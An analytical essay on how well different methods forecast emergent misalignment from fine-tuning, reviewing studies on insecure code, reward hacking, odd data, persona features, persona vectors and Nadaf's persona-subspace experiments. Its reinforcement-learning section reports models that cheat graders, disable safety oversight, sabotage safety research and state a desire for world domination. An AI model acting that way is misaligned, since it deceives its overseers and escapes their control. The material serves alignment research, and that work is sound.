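Small changes of wording are a particular problem for the character-based explanation. In fine-tuning on insecure code, training prompts containing the word "malicious" brought misalignment close to zero, while "You are evil." reduced it much less. Yet it is hard to think of a character who is evil but not malicious. If the loss-based explanation is right, the original model should give the insecure answers a noticeably lower probability after "You are evil." than after "You are malicious.", which anyone with access to its probabilities could check.

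### The first step of training

If intent matters, its influence might be visible in the first update, before the model has learned anything from the data. Nadaf, in work published in July 2026, looked for it in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. For each of a set of prompts unrelated to the training data, Nadaf took one reply that a judge had rated misaligned and one that it had rated aligned. The margin is the log-probability of the misaligned reply minus that of the aligned one. The measurement is

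R = ∇M · u

where ∇M is the margin's gradient and u is the first update that training would make. A positive R means that this update pushes the model toward the misaligned reply.

Nadaf calculated R for the same insecure code with ordinary requests and with educational requests, and compared the two over 75 groups of related prompts. The ordinary version pushed harder toward the misaligned replies in 69% of the groups. The character reading predicts this direction, and the result is unlikely to be chance. But the difference was only about 7% of the push that the two versions share, and the two sets of R values had a correlation of 0.99.

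Training used Adam, a common optimizer whose first update moves every weight by the same amount, so the data determines only whether each weight goes up or down. Unlike the experiments with finished models, this comparison therefore rules out the possibility that the educational version had less to learn and so made a smaller update. The difference that Nadaf measured comes from the direction of the update, which changed with the request. The implied author needn't be the reason, since a request for flawed code also makes the flawed lines less surprising, which leaves the other lines with more influence over the direction.

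The other measurements make it hard to read R as a sign of bad character. Nadaf compared several kinds of training text using the cosine similarity between the two directions. Insecure code scored 0.0192. Ordinary, harmless chat scored higher, at 0.0233, and insecure code with the connection between prompts and answers destroyed scored 0.0316. A random direction scored about 0.000003. If R measured how strongly a text implies a malicious author, harmless chat should have scored near the bottom. Most of the push evidently comes from something that all real text shares, which Nadaf doesn't identify.

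A first training step that points strongly toward misaligned replies doesn't guarantee a misaligned model either. Nadaf also examined three published models that other researchers had made misaligned by training them on bad advice. Their total weight changes pointed toward the misaligned replies five to seven times less strongly than the first step on insecure code did.

R did predict which prompts would change most. Nadaf continued training for 375 steps, measured the margins at six points, and found a correlation of 0.77 to 0.80 between R and the actual movement. Most of this correlation arises because some prompts' margins move easily whatever the training data is. The educational training raised the average margin too.

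Nadaf sampled 400 answers from each trained model to the eight original questions, and the rates of answers judged misaligned overlapped for the two datasets. They ranged from 1.8% to 5.2% (about 7 to 21 answers) after the ordinary insecure code and from 4.5% to 8.0% (about 18 to 32 answers) after the educational version. The rates were if anything higher after the educational version, but there are too few misaligned answers to conclude that the educational framing does harm. The clear contrast seen in GPT-4o did not appear in this 14-billion-parameter model. Insecure code produces little misalignment in models of this size, so there may have been too little for the framing to prevent.

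Nadaf repeated the first-step measurement with inoculation. A prompt that made the bad behavior unsurprising weakened the push toward misaligned replies, and a scrambled prompt of the same length had only about a tenth of the effect. Nadaf didn't train these models further. Since the models' answers no longer differed between the insecure and educational versions by step 375, we can't assume that the smaller push predicts better behavior.

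### When a grader replaces the training answers

In reinforcement learning, the developer doesn't supply answers to copy. The model writes its own, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The quantity that training raises is

J(θ) = E[r(x, y)]

where x is a task, y is an answer that the model with weights θ samples for itself, and r is the grader's score. A forecaster who works from the objective would expect a model that seeks reward. It should do whatever the grader scores highly, and if the grader has a flaw that is easier to exploit than the task is to solve, it should exploit the flaw. The forecast gives no reason to expect cruelty toward a bored user, whose question nobody is grading.

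"Seeks reward" may mean only that the model repeats the kinds of answers that scored well. It may also mean that the model will look for ways to score well in new situations. A forecaster who means this has given the model an aim and is already partway to describing a character, though an opportunist rather than a villain.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI researchers trained o3-mini on coding problems and on health, legal and car-maintenance questions, using one grader that rewarded inaccurate answers and another that rewarded accurate ones. Rewarding inaccurate answers produced broad misalignment, which grew as training went on. The researchers counted answers as misaligned only if they showed an intent to harm or control people or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Seeking reward explains why the model gave wrong legal advice, but not why it gave these malicious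 answers.

The result also rules out one simple explanation of the earlier experiments. In ordinary fine-tuning, another model usually writes the bad answers because a prompt tells it to, so the text might carry traces of the villainous character that model adopted. A grader returns only a score, which can't carry those traces. The researchers infer that general misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already has a representation of it that training can use.

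The starting model mattered more in these reinforcement learning experiments than in fine-tuning on supplied answers. A version of o3-mini that had never had safety training became much more misaligned than the ordinary o3-mini, whereas the lack of safety training made no meaningful difference in the fine-tuning experiments with GPT-4o. This makes sense under either kind of forecast, because reinforcement learning can strengthen only answers that the model already sometimes produces.

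Developers rarely reward bad advice on purpose. They are more likely to reward cheating by accident, with a grader that misses it. The same researchers examined a model from the o3-mini family that had learned to cheat on programming tasks about 80% of the time under a weak grader. A counterpart trained with a stricter grader almost never cheated. Both scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but in more specific tests the cheating model was more likely to answer confidently when it lacked the tools to find the answer, and to disable safety oversight that stood in the way of an assigned goal.

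This is close to what the reward-based forecast implies. A confident answer tends to score better than an admission of ignorance, and disabling the oversight improves performance on the goal. A dishonest character with no wish to hurt anyone would behave the same way, so the result doesn't favor one forecast over the other. But it counts against the idea that any bad behavior in training will bring out the same malicious character.

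Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a more serious outcome in November 2025. Their models learned to exploit graders in a realistic reinforcement-learning setup, and this cheating led to sabotaged safety research and a stated desire for world domination. An opportunist has an obvious reason to cheat, and perhaps a reason to sabotage research that would expose the cheating, but no reason to say it wants to rule the world to someone who isn't grading it. The outcome fits a malicious character better than an opportunistic one.

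According to Dubiński and colleagues, who summarize the study, further safety training on chat-style prompts removed these models' misalignment on chat-style tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the model carried out tasks as an agent. Inoculation, in which a prompt during training permitted the cheating, reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%. The models could still earn the same reward for the same exploits, so someone forecasting from the reward alone would have expected the same misalignment.

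MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that the prompt interrupts a link, learned in pretraining, between this kind of cheating and being misaligned. This is essentially the character reading. The loss-based explanation is that a model with permission to cheat does so more often from the start, so it has less to learn. To go from cheating 1% of the time to 80%, a model has to raise its log-odds of cheating by about 6. If permission already brings it to 50%, the remaining increase is only about 1.4. The published reduction doesn't show which explanation is right, but records of how often the models cheated at the beginning of each run would help distinguish them.

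In a more informative experiment, the same group took finished transcripts of cheating, rewrote the prompts so that the cheating appeared to be allowed, and fine-tuned a model on the result. This did not prevent misalignment, particularly on the agent tests. If permission prevents misalignment by excusing whoever wrote the transcript, it should have worked here too. The loss-based explanation can account for the failure, because the model had not written those transcripts with permission and may have assigned them a lower probability than what it would have written itself. The character reading may still be consistent with the result. Anthropic's models reason in writing before they act, and if the transcripts contained reasoning about breaking a rule, that reasoning would still have suggested a writer who knew it was breaking one, even with the new prompts.

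Dubiński and colleagues found that fixes of this kind, including the educational framing, can leave misbehavior that appears only in some contexts. In their inoculation experiments, the lower the probability the model had assigned to the training answers, the more of this misbehavior remained.

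## What happens when the training data is odd, correct or benign

A forecaster could do fairly well on insecure code, bad medical advice and cheating with the simple rule that bad behavior spreads. The rule doesn't help when the training data contains nothing bad, so such data is a harder test of the three methods. A forecaster who relied on the training loss alone would always expect the model to learn the answers and otherwise stay the same. One who also considered the starting weights would expect the model's other behavior to change more if the original model gave the training answers a lower probability, but couldn't predict what the change would be.

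### Bird names and biographical facts

In 2025, Evans's group fine-tuned a model to give nineteenth-century names for birds. Terry (2026) reports in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* that the model then acted as if it were from the nineteenth century in general. Character-based prediction gets this roughly right, because old bird names appear mostly in old books. But a present-day collector of those books might use the same names and would know about telephones, so a forecaster would have had to guess whether the model gave a higher probability to the collector or to someone from the nineteenth century. Similarity-based prediction would have predicted a larger effect on questions about animals than on questions about government. It could not have predicted the shift in century, because the archaic names were in the answers rather than the questions.

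Evans explained in an interview with Qureshi (2026) that the group also wanted to know whether data with no bad behavior in it could cause misalignment. They fine-tuned a model on answers Adolf Hitler might have given to 90 harmless personal questions, such as his favorite soup or composer. Many people like Wagner, but the 90 answers together identify Hitler. The fine-tuned model said its name was Adolf Hitler and correctly gave his mother's name. It also talked about reclaiming territory for Germany, although the group had carefully kept politics out of the training data. Similar experiments succeeded with US presidents, including early ones who appear much less often in pretraining text.

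Bayes' rule shows how harmless facts can together imply that the Assistant is Hitler. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each fact is true of Hitler and of one in five other people, and that the odds of the Assistant being Hitler start at 1 to 10 million. Each fact multiplies the odds by five. One fact leaves them at 1 to 2 million, ten facts bring them to about even, and twenty make them over 9 million to 1. Real tastes go together, since people from the same time and place like similar music, so each fact would raise the odds by less. But with ninety facts, each could count for much less and Hitler would still be the likely answer. Because no single fact is harmful or makes Hitler likely, a filter that checks training examples one at a time would find nothing wrong.

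The mother's name was not in the training data, so the model must have drawn on what it learned in pretraining. Of the three methods, only character-based prediction can be used to predict that name. The group also knew which name to expect before testing, because they had chosen the man first and built the data around him. Someone given the 90 answers without his name would have had to work out whom they described first. Evans thinks a person might recognize someone so famous, but the same trick could work with an obscure historical figure whom the model knows and the person checking the data doesn't.

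Terry tested a looser inference of the same kind by fine-tuning two copies of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on about 100 examples each. Every example asked for the model's favorite sports team. One copy learned to name teams from the American South and the other teams from coastal states. Terry predicted that the southern copy would become more conservative and the coastal copy more liberal, and chose nine political questions in advance. The models answered each question with a number from 0 to 9.

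The prediction failed. The two copies usually answered alike, with no clear lean in either direction. Both supported the right to bear arms more than the original model did, but they also supported abortion. Both occasionally rated their support for gay marriage at 1, while the original model almost always chose 9. When asked to explain a rating on abortion, the coastal copy once replied, "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection." Terry suggests that the copies may mainly have learned to express opinions, which the original model usually denies having, or may have become somewhat incoherent.

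Terry's expectation was a natural one to hold beforehand, but a defender of character-based prediction may well be right to say that the evidence was too weak. Plenty of liberals support southern teams, and nobody has a hundred favorite teams, so the answers describe a region more than a person. A similarity-based forecaster would have expected the two copies to change on the same questions, because they had the same training prompt, and they did. This is a weak success, since the method can't predict in which direction either copy would move.

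### Unpopular tastes and other odd data

Woodruff (2025), in *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to open-ended questions about music, architecture and atmosphere, each expressing a taste that most people don't share. On the questions from the original study, the model gave misaligned answers 15.9% of the time on average. Training on popular tastes, expressed in the same contexts and just as firmly, had a notably smaller effect. Unpopular tastes caused misalignment even when the answers stated them mildly and explained them at length, and the result also held for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

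Woodruff correctly guessed that training a model to prefer unpopular things, such as accordion polka remixes, could make it misaligned. The guess came from models already misaligned by training on medical disinformation, lies or cheating. When asked about their tastes, these models tended to prefer unpopular things, and they were far more willing than ordinary models to state a preference at all. Most people would have predicted wrongly, because they would picture someone who likes accordion polka remixes as a harmless eccentric.

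Bayes' rule turns this observation into a forecast. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a misaligned character states an unpopular taste in 40% of its answers to such questions, while the ordinary assistant does so in 2%. Each unpopular answer then multiplies the odds of the misaligned character by 20. If those odds start at 1 to 100,000, four such answers make the misaligned character more likely than the ordinary assistant. But a harmless eccentric would fit the answers just as well, so some of the probability would go to that character instead. The forecast therefore depends on how the model divides its probability between eccentric and misaligned characters, and human intuition about people may be a poor guide to that.

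In *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, Bostock (2025) fine-tuned a version of GPT on harmless but scatological answers. The resulting model produced more harmful outputs than a control model trained with the same settings on ordinary answers to the same questions. The training loss started at about 6 for the scatological answers and about 3 for the ordinary ones, and fell to about 1 for both. Because the loss fell further for the scatological model, a forecaster who used both the loss and the starting weights would have expected that model to change more.

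Training on an odd subject does not always cause misalignment. *Will Non-Dual Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* reports that the same subject did not cause it when the answers had a non-dual framing, based on the spiritual idea that the self and the world are not separate. *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* used helpful answers that a model had rewritten to include swearing while keeping the advice accurate. Training on them caused misalignment, but of a different kind from that caused by insecure code. Someone predicting from the character the data implies would at least have expected a difference, since a helper who swears has a different character from a saboteur.

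*Position* suggests more simply that any training far from a model's usual behavior may weaken its safeguards. It repeats the experiments with unpopular tastes and scatological answers on Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, and finds misalignment rates of 5.88% and 4.52%. It proposes treating such rates as a baseline for harmless but unusual data. That baseline can't be meaningfully subtracted from Woodruff's 15.9%, because the models and scoring differ. Still, a forecaster who expects the data to produce a villainous character should say how much more misalignment that character will cause than unusual data would cause anyway.

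### Correct answers and human writing

Training on correct advice produced almost no misalignment in at least one study. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained four open models on medical, legal and security advice generated by a Claude model. Subtly harmful advice produced misalignment rates of 17% to 35%, while good advice never produced more than 0.42%. A forecaster using either training loss or implied character would expect this, because good advice in an assistant's style is roughly what the models would have written themselves.

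Correct answers written by people, however, can cause broad misalignment. Zhang and colleagues took chemistry questions from a question-and-answer site and built two datasets, one pairing each question with its highest-voted answer and the other with its most down-voted answer. Both datasets caused broad misalignment, and the down-voted answers caused more.

A character-based forecaster would have ranked the two datasets correctly but missed the effect of the top-voted answers, since someone whose chemistry answers win the most votes is presumably knowledgeable and helpful. A similarity-based forecaster would have expected both datasets to have the same effect, because their prompts were identical. The training loss doesn't include the votes, though the original model may have assigned lower probability to the down-voted answers.

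Zhang and colleagues raise the possibility of catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a model learned earlier, including its safety training. A model that has lost some of its safety training could give harmful answers without taking on any particular character. Forgetting would explain why even good chemistry answers did some damage, but on its own it wouldn't explain why the bad ones did more.

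Vetter and colleagues compared human and model writing more directly. They searched a million web documents for the ones that most strongly activated internal features linked to misalignment. Many of these were about villains and domination. They then had a model write a user request that each selected document could answer. In one version of the training data, GPT-4o mini only removed web clutter and kept the human writer's content and tone. In the other, it wrote a new request and answer based on the document. The table shows the results for two of Google's Gemma models, trained at the same learning rate on 1,000 examples of each kind.

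| Training data | Gemma 2 9B: misaligned | Gemma 2 9B: incoherent | Gemma 3 27B: misaligned | Gemma 3 27B: incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written documents, cleaned up | 2.3% | 73% | 4.6% | 32% |
| Model-written answers from the same documents | 6.3% | 16% | 10.4% | 10% |

At lower learning rates, the Gemma models trained on human writing stayed more coherent but were rarely misaligned. Vetter and colleagues conclude that the model-written answers reliably caused emergent misalignment and the human-written documents did not. The subject matter also affected the results, since model-written answers based on randomly chosen documents produced misalignment rates of only about 4% in both models.

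The comparison is complicated by incoherent answers, which can't count as misaligned. After training on human writing, only 27% of Gemma 2's answers were coherent and 2.3% were misaligned, so about 9% of the coherent answers were misaligned. The same calculation gives about 7% for the model-written data. For Gemma 3, the corresponding rates are 7% and 12%. These figures rest on few misaligned answers, and a model that mostly writes nonsense hardly has a villainous character, but the human documents may have been less harmless than the overall rates suggest.

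It isn't clear what a character-based forecaster should have predicted. Much of the human writing came from blogs and fan pages about fictional characters, and describing a villain for other fans doesn't imply that the writer is malicious. When GPT-4o mini turned the same material into an assistant's answer, it may have produced text that a malicious assistant would be more likely to write. If so, the two versions implied different authors, but a forecaster who considered only their content would have expected both to cause misalignment. A loss-based forecaster might have expected the human writing to do more damage, because chat models don't usually write like web pages, and it did do more damage to coherence.

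Vetter and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, nobody had shown emergent misalignment after fine-tuning on human-written data. The chemistry result, published two months earlier, appears to be a counterexample. The two studies may have measured different things, since Zhang and colleagues worked mostly with average scores, which broken answers might also lower. Or the format may matter more than who wrote the text. The chemists were answering real questions, whereas a model had to invent questions for the web documents to answer. Vetter and colleagues leave open whether format or model-generated phrasing made their synthetic data effective, and the chemistry answers are some evidence for format.

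### Training on good conduct

Good conduct in training might make a model better in general, just as bad conduct can make it worse. Evans told Qureshi that he would expect a misaligned model trained on very ethical behavior in one narrow domain to become more ethical in others. Two earlier results support this expectation. The University of Massachusetts Amherst researchers got wider safety by training on safe answers in two categories, and Askin and colleagues realigned misaligned models.

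Character-based prediction would suggest that good conduct spreads less easily than bad, because good conduct is weaker evidence about character, since malicious people also behave well much of the time. In the earlier example, the malicious engineer wrote vulnerable code 60% of the time and the careful professional 1% of the time. One vulnerable answer therefore multiplies the odds of malice over care by 60, but one sound answer multiplies the odds of care over malice by only about 2.5 (0.99 divided by 0.40). It takes four or five sound answers to cancel a single vulnerable one.

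Askin and colleagues found that the spread of good conduct depended less on the training task than the spread of bad conduct had. A likely explanation is that their misaligned models had recently been well-behaved assistants, so a little training on good answers may have been enough to bring back habits that fine-tuning had suppressed. A model that never had those habits would be a better test of how good conduct spreads.

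Even if good conduct spreads, Evans doubts that developers can rely on it. Models can be misaligned in many ways, nearly all of them bad, while developers want one particular kind of good behavior. Anthropic's constitution describing the behavior it wants from Claude runs to about 100 pages. Developers also need that behavior to be extremely reliable, because a 1-in-1,000 chance of seriously misaligned behavior would affect about a million people a month if a billion people used the model.

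### Scoring the forecasts

The table lists the results. Predictions from "loss alone" don't take the starting weights into account. Similarity-based prediction doesn't cover what kind of change will occur, so for several datasets the results can't test it.

| Training data | Result elsewhere | Loss alone | Implied character | Similarity to training prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nineteenth-century bird names | Nineteenth-century behavior | Wrong | Right, if the author is from the period | No forecast of the kind of change |
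| 90 facts that fit Hitler | Hitler's name, family and politics | Wrong | Right in detail | No forecast of the kind of change |
| Southern or coastal sports teams | Similar political changes in both models | Wrong | Wrong | Right that both would change alike |
| Unpopular tastes | Misalignment | Wrong | Wrong by intuition, right from misaligned models' tastes | No forecast of the kind of change |
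| Good advice in an assistant's style | Almost no misalignment | Right | Right | No forecast of the kind of change |
| Top-voted and down-voted chemistry answers | Misalignment from both, more from down-voted | Wrong | Right about the order, wrong about top-voted | Wrong about the difference |
| Human-written and model-written versions of the same documents | Mostly incoherence from human, misalignment from model-written | Wrong | Depends on who the author seems to be | No clear difference expected |
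| Safe conduct in two categories | Safer in other categories | Wrong | Right | No forecast of the kind of change |

Character-based prediction works best when the answers point clearly to one kind of author, and worst when a human reader has to guess what the model associates with a taste or a style. The comparison is limited because the experiments used different models, data and scoring methods. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* says that researchers cannot test the rival explanations of emergent misalignment against one another for the same reason. Most of the forecasts are also reconstructions by someone who knows the results, although Terry's and Woodruff's forecasts and the choice of Hitler came before their results.

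Explaining results after the fact favors character-based prediction, because it is easy to find a character that fits almost any result. The person with unpopular tastes becomes a provocateur who enjoys upsetting people, and the top-voted chemist becomes a curt expert with no patience for beginners. If the tastes had caused no misalignment, the same person could have been described as a harmless eccentric. This hindsight objection to the persona selection model also applies to loss-based prediction once it takes starting weights into account, because someone can explain any change by saying that the training data and the test questions must have shared a feature.

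A forecast counts as a test only if it names the character and at least one plausible rival, and includes questions that the two would answer differently. A reader of Woodruff's note proposed such a test to find out whether the fine-tuned model had become evil or had merely learned to say unpopular things. These are hard to tell apart when the evil answers are also unpopular, so the reader asked Claude for opinions that it considers both helpful and unpopular. One was that "follow your passion" is overrated career advice. If the fine-tuned model still calls the advice overrated, it has probably learned to be unpopular, and if it starts to recommend the advice, it has probably learned to be unhelpful. The reader predicted a third answer, both unpopular and unhelpful, such as choosing the job with the highest salary and spending all the money on yourself.

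Another reader suggested keeping the tastes the same but changing how or where they are expressed. Someone who admits with embarrassment to liking an unfashionable band seems honest, while someone who says so with a smirk seems to want a reaction. Praise for funeral doom is ordinary on a doom-metal forum, where praise for Taylor Swift would be provocative. If the model becomes misaligned because it infers a provocateur, misalignment should depend on the manner and setting. If the unusual tastes themselves cause it, it should appear regardless of either.

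A forecast should also include a probability, so that a confident mistake gets a larger penalty than a cautious one. The penalty can be the one used in the training loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. Suppose one forecaster gave an 80% chance that Terry's southern copy would be more conservative than the coastal one, and another gave 55%. If the forecast counts as wrong, the first forecaster's penalty is 1.61 and the second's is 0.80. A prediction that the models' politics would change somehow would have been right, but anyone who expected unusual training to make the models erratic could have made it too.

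A forecaster could also use the original model, rather than a human reader's judgment, to estimate what kind of character likes polka remixes. Before any fine-tuning, the forecaster would prompt the model to play each of several candidate characters and measure how probable the training answers are in each role. The forecaster would then ask the best-fitting character the test questions and use its answers as the prediction. The forecaster still has to put the right character on the list, and Li and colleagues' results with evil prompts suggest that a prompted character may not behave like a trained one.

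## Whether the character was in the model before fine-tuning

A forecaster can use the original model to work out which character fits a dataset only if that model could already represent the character. According to the persona selection model, the original model could, because pretraining had exposed it to many kinds of villains. Fine-tuning then only gave one of them more weight. But fine-tuning might have built the malicious behavior from scratch, or damaged whatever had kept the model well behaved. In either case, studying the original model would give little warning.

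Several groups have searched inside models for such a character and found representations of bad characters that exist before fine-tuning and strongly affect behavior. They have had more difficulty showing that fine-tuning works by strengthening these representations, or that the representations came from pretraining rather than from later training as an assistant.

### Features and steering

At each token, a layer of a language model produces thousands of activations, which mean little individually. Researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild these activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few directions for each token. Each direction is called a feature, and researchers interpret it by reading the passages on which it is most active.

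To find out whether a feature affects behavior, researchers steer the model, which means adding the direction to its activations while it writes:

h′ = h + αd

Here h is the original list of activations, d is the direction and α sets the strength. A negative α pushes the model the other way. Strong steering can make the answers incoherent, so the studies below report the largest effect achieved while at least 90% of the answers stayed coherent.

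In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from the base model underlying GPT-4o, expecting the features that matter for generalization to have formed in pretraining. They ran GPT-4o on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning it on each of nine narrow datasets, one of insecure code and eight of wrong answers on subjects such as health and law. They then took the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most and steered with each. They ended up with ten that made the original GPT-4o misaligned when added to its activations and made the fine-tuned copies behave better when subtracted.

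They named the strongest one the "toxic persona" feature. In web text it responds most to quotations from morally dubious characters, such as a German wartime pilot laughing about firing on a crowded market square. In chats it responds most to jailbreaks that ask the model to adopt a persona. Steering the original GPT-4o with it raised the misalignment score from 0% to 57%. Fine-tuning produced scores of 56% to 71% with wrong answers and 20% with insecure code.

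The feature's activity after fine-tuning separated all the misaligned models from the aligned ones. It also rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, even though the models still scored 0% for misalignment. This fits the earlier illustration of late misalignment, in which a broad shift begins with the first update but stays invisible until it is large.

According to the paper, strengthening a persona who would give the wrong answers makes those answers more probable, which lowers the training loss. It also strengthens the persona's other traits. On this account, the model must change somehow to lower the loss, and what it already contains determines how it changes.

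The method was partly bound to find old features, because a dictionary built from the base model can describe a fine-tuned model only in terms of the base model's features. If fine-tuning had created something new, the comparison would have missed it or described it as a mixture of old features. Vetter and colleagues, who used a similar method, acknowledge that it shows only which existing features become stronger or weaker. The steering results don't have this problem, because the dictionary didn't guarantee that adding an old feature would make GPT-4o malicious.

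The ten features also represent more than one kind of character. Several represent sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice and sarcasm in fiction. Models trained on obviously wrong advice activated the sarcasm features more and gave more absurd answers, while models trained on subtly wrong advice activated a feature for understatement. Training on insecure code produced the most distinctive pattern of misbehavior, and no dataset produced the same pattern as any single feature. A forecaster who expected one evil character would have missed these differences, though a mixture of characters fits them fairly well.

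Vetter and colleagues looked for similar features in four open models. They compared copies trained on harmful advice with copies trained on good advice in the same domain, so that changes due to the topic would cancel out. After harmful training, features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play became more active, while features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity became less active.

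Of the 126 features that looked relevant, 25 caused coherent misalignment when the researchers steered with them. The largest effect came from a feature in Gemma 3 27B that responds to attempts to put an assistant into an "evil" or "uncensored" mode. Steering with it produced a misalignment rate of 62%, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. Random features from the same pool of changed features almost never caused coherent misalignment.

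The 62% result shows how readily the model can play a harmful assistant, but it is weaker evidence about fine-tuning. Steering with a feature for evil-assistant requests is much like making such a request, and Li and colleagues found that models prompted to be evil misbehaved in a different pattern from fine-tuned ones. Suppressing a feature in an already misaligned model is a more relevant test, but the results were mixed. Suppressing one feature in Gemma 2 lowered the misalignment rate to about 1% across domains, but suppressing the features that best induced misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not restore good behavior across domains. In Llama, strengthening a feature for the assistant's statements about its own role cut the misalignment rate after fine-tuning on bad medical advice from 23% to under 2%. Losing the assistant's character may therefore matter as much as gaining a worse one.

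### Persona vectors and the shared direction

Researchers can also find a direction for a trait without a dictionary. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes an automated method that starts from a trait's name, such as "evil", and a description. The method generates prompts that bring out the trait and prompts that bring out its opposite, then takes the difference between the activations they produce. Steering with the "evil" vector made two open models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, talk about unethical acts. Steering with vectors for flattery and for making up facts produced those behaviors too.

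Adding the evil vector during fine-tuning protected a model from becoming evil, which Anthropic compares to a vaccine. The vector already supplies the change that the training data would otherwise produce in the weights. The formula that Wichers and colleagues proposed for inoculation prompts gives the same prediction.

The formula also implies that steering the model away from a trait during fine-tuning should leave it with more of that trait afterward. If the training answers score 80 for a trait and steering takes the model to −20, training has to add 100, and all of that remains when the steering stops. Nadaf reports that when Drake and Eberstadt steered a 7-billion-parameter model away from the persona direction during fine-tuning, broad misalignment rose from 24% to 51%, though they ran each condition only once.

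Researchers can also use persona vectors to predict which traits a dataset will produce, by measuring how strongly its examples activate each vector before any fine-tuning. Anthropic says this method predicted well which datasets would produce which traits. It also picked out real conversations that a judge model had not flagged, such as requests for romantic role-play, which activated the flattery vector. Models trained on the examples that scored highest for a trait showed more of that trait than models trained on random examples.

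This still predicts from character, but it uses the model's own associations instead of a person's guess. It could help where human intuition fails, as with unpopular musical tastes. But the forecaster still has to choose which traits to measure, and someone measuring only a vector for evil would not have predicted that training on old bird names makes a model act as if it were in the nineteenth century.

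Anna Soligo and colleagues claimed that different datasets lead to nearly the same misalignment direction, which seemed to support the selection view. If bad medical advice and reckless sports advice move a model the same way, something in the original model most likely makes this direction easy to use. Nadaf checked the claim on three published models that other researchers had trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice. The changes in their activations scored 0.90 on a measure of sharing, against 0.11 for matched random changes. However, all three datasets consist of chat-style advice, and the direction for insecure code is very different in at least one model.

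### Removing the persona during fine-tuning

Most of this work found its directions by studying a misaligned model or asking a model to behave badly. Nadaf, working with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, instead fixed the directions before using any misaligned model, then tested what happened without them.

Nadaf had the model write a response under a neutral prompt, then read it twice, once under a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once under a prompt that described the speaker as carefully cautious. The response was the same both times, so the difference in activations came from the description of the speaker. Nadaf repeated this for many pairs of prompts and kept the four main directions of difference in each of four domains, including code.

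Four directions define a four-dimensional subspace of the 5,120-dimensional activation space. Nadaf measured the overlap between two subspaces as the fraction of the squared length of directions in one that lies inside the other, so identical subspaces have an overlap of 1. Two random four-dimensional subspaces would have an overlap of 4/5,120, or about 0.0008. The persona subspaces for different domains had an average overlap of 0.513, 657 times as much.

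The common core of the persona subspaces is mostly something other than style. Tone might have explained the overlap between these subspaces, since reckless people write differently from cautious ones. Nadaf made similar subspaces for formal and casual style, and these overlapped one another even more, at 0.801. But their common core shared only 0.182 with the persona core, though this is still far above chance.

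Next, Nadaf fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing the persona subspace from its activations at every step. If U is a matrix whose columns are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace, the activations become

h′ = h − UUᵀh

which deletes the part of h that lies in the subspace and leaves the rest. In the opposite experiment, Nadaf added the subspace to the activations of the original model, without any fine-tuning. The judged answers came from 83 questions, including the eight original ones.

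| Intervention | Misalignment rate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the subspace from activations during fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.7% with nothing removed, 27.5% with a random subspace removed |
| Add the subspace to the original model | Up to 45.4% | No misalignment from a random direction of the same size |
| Remove the subspace from the weight updates | 26.6% | 26.7% with nothing removed |
| Remove the subspace from the finished model as it answers | 36% lower than before | 1.6% higher with a random subspace removed |

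Without the subspace, the fine-tuned model gave no misaligned answers to any of the 83 questions. When Nadaf added the subspace to the original model, the misalignment rate rose with the strength of the addition, from 0.3% to 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%, while at least 98% of the answers stayed coherent. At the highest of these strengths, the original model was more misaligned than the fine-tuned one on seven of the eight original questions. These results are the best causal evidence that a representation present before fine-tuning can produce emergent misalignment.

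Removing the subspace might have worked by disturbing the assistant's character in general, because the subspace partly overlaps with a direction that other researchers have linked to the default assistant. Nadaf therefore repeated the experiment with the overlapping part excluded from the subspace, and the misalignment rate was still 0.0%.

The last row of the table limits the claim, because removing the subspace after fine-tuning leaves almost two-thirds of the misalignment in place. Fine-tuning may have spread the behavior to other parts of the model, or removing the subspace this late may be too weak an intervention to eliminate it. Nadaf's measurements don't distinguish between these explanations.

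Surprisingly, preventing the weights from changing along the persona directions did almost nothing to reduce misalignment, even though deleting the same directions from the activations prevented it entirely. Fine-tuning apparently makes the model use the persona through other changes to its weights. The size or direction of the weight changes may therefore mislead a loss-based forecaster. The comparison is imperfect because the two experiments trained different sets of weights.

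The biggest difficulty is that removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning to give bad advice, and its score on this narrow behavior fell from 0.902 to 0.000. An intervention that removed only the broad effect would have left the model reckless about medicine and decent about everything else. The score is not independent evidence, because Nadaf measured bad advice with the same alignment judge, so a model that improves on every question automatically scores lower. Nadaf also suggests that giving reckless advice on one subject may itself be part of the persona.

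Or the removal may have left the model unable to represent any bad character. A related experiment suggests this is possible. Nadaf prevented fine-tuning from changing a set of weight directions that the three published bad-advice models shared. Broad misalignment fell a little, but the model also became much worse at writing as a capable bad author when asked to. Blocking random directions did not have this side effect. The experiment supports the claim that a model must be able to represent a bad character to become one, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning chose one bad character from among several.

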